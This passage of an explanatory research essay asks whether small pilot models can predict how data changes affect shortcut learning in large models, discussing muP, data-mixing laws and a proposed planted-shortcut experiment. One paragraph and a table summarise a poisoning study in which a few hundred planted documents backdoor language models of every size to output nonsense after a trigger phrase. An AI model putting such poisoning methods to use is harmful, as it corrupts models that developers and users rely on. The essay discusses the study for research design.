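The best mixture of data can also change gradually with model size. *Explaining Data Mixing Scaling Laws* (2026) fitted a formula to small runs and used it to adjust the mixture for a model with 700 million parameters. The adjusted mixture beat the one that was best for a 200-million-parameter model. A team could try the same approach with shortcuts, by estimating how many counterexamples are needed to repair a shortcut at two or three small sizes and extrapolating to larger ones.

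### Making training comparable across widths

The maximal update parameterisation (μP) let Khaddaj and colleagues use the same settings for image networks of every width. Vyas and colleagues' results also depend on μP.

In an ordinary network, a learning rate that suits a narrow layer can be far too high for a wide one. Each neuron adds up signals from every neuron in the layer before it. Suppose each signal is about 1 in size and a training step changes each incoming weight by 0.001 in the direction that raises the total. The total then rises by 0.1 if the previous layer has 100 neurons, but by 10 if it has 10,000. With Adam, a common training algorithm, μP divides the learning rate of such layers by their width, so the total rises by about 0.1 in both cases. μP also makes the initial output weights smaller in wider networks.

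*Tensor Programs V* (2022) showed that with maximal update parametrization (μP), the best learning rate stays nearly the same as a network gets wider. According to Microsoft's *Maximal Update Parametrization (μP)*, the method's developers tuned a language model with 40 million parameters and used the same settings for one with 6.7 billion. The larger model outperformed the published GPT-3 model of that size, and the tuning took only 7% as much compute as training the larger model.

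The theory is still incomplete. *A Proof of Learning Rate Transfer under μP* (2025) covers only linear networks, and *Quantifying Hyperparameter Transfer and the Importance of Embedding Layer Learning Rate* (2026) describes a general proof as an open problem. The method also has practical limits. *How to Set the Learning Rate for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) cites research in which the settings transferred mainly early in training, unless the researchers also adjusted the penalty on large weights.

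Vyas and colleagues found that networks of different widths trained with μP made similar predictions early in training and had similar internal activity. In language models, for example, attention patterns, which determine how much each word draws on earlier ones, became nearly identical as width increased.

When narrow networks fell behind wide ones later in training, chance was not the main cause. Vyas and colleagues averaged the outputs of many narrow networks with different random starting values, and the average still did worse than a single wide network. Repeating a small pilot with more seeds therefore shows how much small models vary, but it does not remove the difference between small and large ones.

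### A ladder of sizes with planted shortcuts

None of these studies measured which feature a model uses. Two datasets can lead to the same average loss in both a small and a large model even though only the large one relies on a shortcut. A more direct experiment would be to train models of increasing size, say 10 million, 100 million, 1 billion and 10 billion parameters, on data with planted shortcuts.

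The researchers would pair each shortcut with a core feature that always gives the right answer. The shortcuts would vary in how obvious and how common they are, and would fail in 0.1% to 10% of cases. At every model size, the researchers would train one set of models on the original data and others on data repaired by randomising one shortcut to varying degrees. A cue-conflict test would then measure how much each repair reduced the model's reliance on the shortcut. The main result would be a version of decision accuracy, the share of pairs of repairs for which a small model correctly predicts which works better in the large one.

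Several controls would be necessary:

- a version of the data in which the cue is present but unrelated to the answer, to measure the cue's effect when training gives no reason to use it
- several seeds at each size, and learning rates adjusted for width
- separate tests of the number and the share of counterexamples
- a search of the largest models for shortcuts that nobody planted

Three studies have parts of this design:

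| Study | Model sizes | What the models could learn | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* | 600 million to 13 billion | a planted trigger phrase | a competing core feature |
| Gu and colleagues | 14 million to 6.9 billion | planted facts | a shortcut |
| Murray and colleagues | 8 to 405 billion | accidental shortcuts | changes to the data at each size |

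Souly and colleagues come closest in method. They trained each model three times and planted documents that taught it to produce nonsense after a trigger phrase. A few hundred such documents were enough at every size, although the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much ordinary text as the smallest. The models also learned the trigger at similar stages of training. A pilot that cut the planted documents in proportion to the rest of the data could therefore miss a cue of this kind that the full-scale model would learn. But no other feature in the planted documents explained the nonsense, so the experiment can't show whether models of different sizes would rely on the trigger when a better feature was available.

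Murray and colleagues studied real shortcuts, and one of their experiments changed the training data. Tülu 3 often ends its answers to two-part mathematics problems with "I hope it is correct", because more than 100,000 of its training examples do. The researchers trained models on different numbers of these problems with the phrase and without it. How often a model used the phrase depended on both numbers, and no model used it when it was absent from the training examples. Repeating the experiment at 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters would show whether the same change to the data has the same effect at each size, though this phrase does not affect whether the answers are right.

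Researchers could also look for shortcuts that nobody has thought of. *ModelDiff* (Shah, Park et al., 2022) uses datamodels to find groups of test images for which two training methods depend on different training examples. A person then guesses what the images have in common and tests the guess by adding that feature to other images. On Waterbirds, adding a yellow patch raised the confidence in "landbird" by 12% in networks trained from random weights but lowered it by 4% in pretrained ones. Adding a human face raised it by 4% in the pretrained networks but lowered it by 1% in the others. Shah and colleagues did not compare model sizes, but their method could do so if the small and large networks trained on the same images. It requires several trained networks of each size, so it suits researchers who are training a ladder of models better than a team that can afford only one large run.

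Researchers could start without training anything new by running cue-conflict tests on the models that Magnusson and colleagues have released, which cover 25 text collections and 14 sizes. If small models' reliance on, say, word overlap varied across collections in the same way as that of the 1-billion-parameter models, this would be the first direct evidence that a pilot can predict how a change in the data affects a shortcut. Existing collections differ in many ways at once, so researchers would still need planted shortcuts to find out which change was responsible.
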